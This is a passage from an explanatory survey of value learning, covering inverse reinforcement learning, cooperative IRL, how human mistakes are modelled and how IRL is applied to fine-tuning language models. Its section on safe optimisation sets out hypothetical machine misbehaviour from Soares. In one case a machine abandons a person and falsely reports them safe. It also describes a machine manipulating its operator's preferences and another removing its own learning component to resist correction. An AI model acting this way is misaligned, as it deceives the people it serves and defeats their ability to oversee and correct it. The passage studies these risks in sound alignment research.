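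In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise added. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, it is most likely "reproductive success," which is not what people want a machine to pursue for them.

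*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) calls the assumption that the demonstrator is competent a big limitation when that person is still learning the task. A newcomer to a city may take a slow route to work for weeks, and an algorithm that assumes competence will infer that they prefer that route.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person giving demonstrations is improving, rather than already competent. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero. In the other, their behavior converges to that of a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some methods of inferring the reward work under these conditions and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

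### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A person who knows that a robot is watching has a reason to teach it instead of just making coffee efficiently. They could show it where the spare beans are and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) therefore describes value alignment as a two-player game between the person and the robot.

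In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Both players gain when the robot's estimate improves, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

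Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at first. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one item of each kind instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The total is then 1 + 50 = 51. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the human gains about 4 overall.

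Expert behavior isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it, which contradicts the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in whatever way teaches the robot fastest.

They tested the idea on a grid with several areas of high reward. The expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A teaching demonstration visited more than one area. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned a better reward from the teaching demonstrations on every measure, even though it used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. It did best when it assumed the human was moderately noisy, because a robot that assumes random behavior learns nothing, and many rewards predict the same path if it assumes perfect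 behavior.

The teacher in this experiment was a program that knew how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes both players follow an agreed plan, which is infeasible with real people.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable. In a simulated cooking task, the human sometimes waited instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up was more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. The pair outperformed a robot using standard IRL, but the paper describes the method as still far from solving value alignment in the real world.

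### A learner can model their mistakes

People also make mistakes when nobody is watching, and to outperform them, an agent must know which parts of their behavior are mistakes. Christiano isolates this difficulty in the "easy goal inference problem." Suppose a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

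More accurate prediction doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect model of a person's behavior would only allow a machine to mimic the person, mistakes included. Any improvement on the person's behavior has to come from a model of the mistakes, which determines what the machine should keep and what it should drop. Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports his doubt, because it shows that behavior alone is not enough to separate a person's reward from their way of planning.

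Evans and colleagues tried to model two particular mistakes, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow counts for only $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 counts for $3.44 and the $100 for $3.23, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

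In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation and stops at a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that allows for discounting of future rewards can explain both paths by a preference for the café.

Evans and colleagues then gave their model three episodes in which a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% chose the café, which Evans and colleagues describe as agreement with their model. But the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided.

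These results suggest that a learner can correct for mistakes when someone has told it which kinds to expect. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues extend the approach to people who plan only a few steps ahead. Their method infers people's goals from actions that fail. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

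Shah suggests judging every value learning proposal by the model of mistakes it implies. In the comments on his post, for instance, he discusses a plan to ask people how they want their lives to go and to trust those answers over everything else they do. He considers this better than most models of mistakes, though people could be wrong about how they want their lives to go.

### The reward holds in new situations

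Russell expected learned rewards to transfer to new environments, but the rewards AIRL learned did so only some of the time. Fu and colleagues tested transfer by changing only a maze wall or two of a simulated ant's legs, and a value learner would face much larger changes than these.

Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to recognize the weather. A value learner could make a similar mistake. If its training data contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, it may learn to value human-shaped objects that look happy, and build mechanical figures that do. The data would contain no counterexample because nobody would think to include one.

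One remedy is for the learner to identify what the data leave ambiguous and ask the programmers about it. But the data leave many things ambiguous, and the learner may ask about unimportant ones first. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether brains matter only after the programmers have lost interest.

The learner's own concepts may also change. Soares describes a machine that has to produce diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a theory of physics with protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects, its model of the world may no longer contain any "carbon atoms" for its goal to refer to.

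Christiano replies that in narrow value learning, the system can keep collecting data and asking questions as circumstances change, so it never has to extrapolate very far. Leike and colleagues rely on continuing feedback for the same reason.

Ambitious value learning needs a utility function that covers situations nobody has experienced. Shah sets this difficulty aside by assuming unlimited data, including observations of people placed in any simulated environment with false memories of how they got there. A commenter objected that a different life would produce a person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, but conceded that if the objection is right, finding a person's true utility function is probably hopeless.

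### An agent can safely optimize it

If a robot learned the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning and adopted it as its own, it would try to drink coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) by having the robot maximize the human's reward, which it initially does not know. They recommend building machines that converge on the right purpose as they work, instead of fixing their purpose at the start.

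Soares's objections concern what the person can observe and change. An operator might ask a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the savings to make the operator's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who believes the report may be happier than if the machine had done its job. A reward inferred only from how people respond to what they see could therefore favor deception.

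The machine might also change the operator's preferences. If it scores outcomes by those preferences, it can raise the score by making them easier to satisfy. Designers can't forbid all influence, because even asking a question influences the person who answers it. CIRL avoids the problem only by assuming that θ stays fixed throughout the game.

The machine might also prevent its own correction. If it values mechanical smiling faces and foresees that more training would change this, it may remove the part of itself that learns. Soares and others call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist being corrected or shut down, and Soares reports that no complete design for one existed. Uncertainty about θ helps, because a CIRL robot expects to earn more reward once it knows more about the human. But its initial list of possible rewards must include the true one. For example, a robot that considers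 only paperclips and staples can't learn that its owner wants neither, however long it watches.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. Suppose this person smokes nine times out of ten when cigarettes are within reach.

A policy cloned from someone who smokes on nine out of ten occasions would select smoking at the same rate, but it would not represent whether the person likes smoking, regrets it or has ever thought about it.

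If a person smokes with probability 0.9 and abstains with probability 0.1, maximum-entropy IRL would give smoking a reward log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 higher than abstaining. This reward explains the behavior well and predicts future smoking accurately, but a household robot that maximized it would keep the person supplied with cigarettes.

A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting can do better, but only with the right evidence. Suppose k = 1 and a cigarette is worth 2 when smoked but has a health cost c four steps later. At the moment of choice, the cost counts for c/5, so a person who always takes the better-looking option smokes whenever c is less than 10. Seeing this person smoke therefore doesn't show whether a cigarette is good for them overall (c below 2) or very bad.

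Suppose they also leave their cigarettes at home, ten steps before they would have smoked one. At that distance the pleasure counts for 2/11 and the harm for c/15, so c must be greater than about 2.7, and smoking is worse than not smoking by the person's own standards. This conclusion depends on assuming hyperbolic discounting. A learner with different assumptions might infer that the person was afraid of being caught.

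The person could also rank recordings of their own days. If they rank smoke-free days highest, a reward trained on the rankings, as in T-REX, will be higher for not smoking, which fits their wish to quit. This requires no model of discounting, but it treats the ranking as more trustworthy than the behavior. The person might also rank the days differently during a craving, so someone has to decide which ranking to use.

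The ranking also doesn't determine how the robot should help. If the smoke-free days were mostly days spent alone, the network might learn to reward solitude. If no recording shows a robot locking up the cigarettes, the ranking doesn't indicate whether the person would accept that. A narrow value learner might offer a reminder the person had asked for, while an ambitious one would have to know how the person would weigh health, pleasure and independence after careful thought.

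### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning

In language models, the demonstrations are texts that people have written. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state s consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the dynamics simply append it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to minimize

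−Σ log π(a | s)

over the tokens of those answers. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the token that the person wrote, that token adds 0.22 to the loss. This is behavioral cloning, as *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) and several other works point out.

During training, a language model always predicts the next token of a person's text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake in a solution to a math problem can therefore lead it into states that no demonstration covers, just as a misplaced foot can for a robot trained by behavioral cloning. GAIL addresses this problem by letting the learner practice, which is much easier with text than with robots because the dynamics are known exactly and the model can generate as many answers as the computing budget allows.

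*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the field's reliance on comparison data and argues that expert demonstrations are more realistic in some settings. It examines ways to match the distribution of the demonstrations, as GAIL does, instead of only predicting them token by token.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning at Google DeepMind with GAIL and with inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), a method from 2021 that needs no discriminator. They rewrote the IQ-Learn loss as the average, over the tokens of the demonstrations, of

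λ[v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′)]² − log π(a | s)

The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the only term left when λ = 0. The bracket contains a learned value v for the text before and after the token. Apart from a scale factor, the bracket equals the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula would infer from the policy. The method therefore fits the demonstrations while keeping the implied rewards small, which ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows. The method needs no new samples from the model.

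Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks that included one-sentence news summaries and grade-school math problems. Both IRL methods matched or outperformed fine-tuning, with the clearest gains in math. They call the gains "small but notable." The IRL models also gave more varied answers, which is useful if people will later compare them.

GAIL relied heavily on fine-tuning. Wulfmeier and colleagues initialized it from fine-tuned models and added the fine-tuning loss to its objective, so their experiments did not compare pure adversarial imitation with pure cloning. They also analyzed the rewards that IRL extracted and described using these rewards in later stages of training as a potential benefit.

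Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, train an explicit reward model. For a prompt x, let y be the person's answer and ỹ the language model's own. The reward model tries to maximize the average of

[r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)] / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the policy π tries to minimize it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the original model π_ref. In each round, the reward model raises the scores of human answers and lowers those of the model's answers, and the policy then adapts to the new reward. The structure is the same as GAIL's, with the penalty for leaving the original model in place of the entropy bonus.

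The penalty makes the method change the original model less than cloning does. Suppose the original model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is of the third. Cloning moves all the probability to the third answer. If the reward cannot exceed 2β, the IRL method gives that answer 79% of the probability and divides the rest between the other two.

It also keeps the reward from becoming flat. If the policy matches the human writers perfectly, the reward equals β log(π_E / π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π_E is the writers' distribution and π_ref is the original model's. The reward is high for whatever the writers produce more often than the original model does, which may be correct reasoning or a habit of apologizing.

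Li and colleagues applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The score on a public leaderboard that averages several tests rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. They also trained models on only the better answer from each pair in a set of human comparisons. On new pairs, the fine-tuned model gave the worse answer a higher probability, while the IRL models favored the better one. This test measured the trained models' probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a new model could learn from the reward alone.

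*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning already optimizes a form of the IQ-Learn objective, so every fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for each token. The paper then extracts this reward, measures it against a baseline and uses it for a further round of reinforcement learning.

Learned rewards are easier to reuse for text in one respect. AIRL's rewards had to keep working when the dynamics changed, but in text the dynamics are fixed because choosing a token always adds it to the text. The reward has to generalize to new prompts instead. Once a model runs programs or talks to people, though, the consequences of its words depend on more than the text, so the reward must again work under changing dynamics.

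### What developers take from demonstrations and from preferences

Despite these studies, developers mostly use demonstrations for cloning. *Beyond Imitation* reports that learning from demonstrations almost always means supervised fine-tuning. Wulfmeier and colleagues add that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, is also imitation. Demonstrations thus supply most of a model's language and knowledge, as well as its initial behavior as an assistant.

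Developers usually derive the explicit reward from preferences, by fitting a reward model to comparisons of answers with the same pairwise loss as T-REX. They then use the reward model to improve the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, treating the logarithm of π/π_ref as the reward. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as many math problems, developers can reward correctness directly.

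*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* attributes the popularity of preference data to its being easy to collect at scale. Comparisons also include bad answers, so a reward model can be trained to score them lower. Training on demonstrations alone requires treating the language model's own answers as the bad ones, which becomes a poor assumption once the language model writes as well as the people who wrote the demonstrations.

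Preference labels have drawbacks too. The survey notes that they can be noisy, ambiguous and expensive to collect, and that showing users' data to annotators creates a privacy risk. It suggests that demonstrations and written critiques can be more informative for personal or open-ended tasks, where a user's letters may reveal more about their taste than a stranger's choice between two drafts.

In Christiano's terms, a reward model trained on comparisons is a narrow value learner. It learns which of two answers to a prompt a rater preferred, and raters usually choose soon after reading both. A rater who enjoys a flattering answer today but would want a candid one on reflection is in much the same position as the smoker, and a comparison made today records only the preference for flattery.
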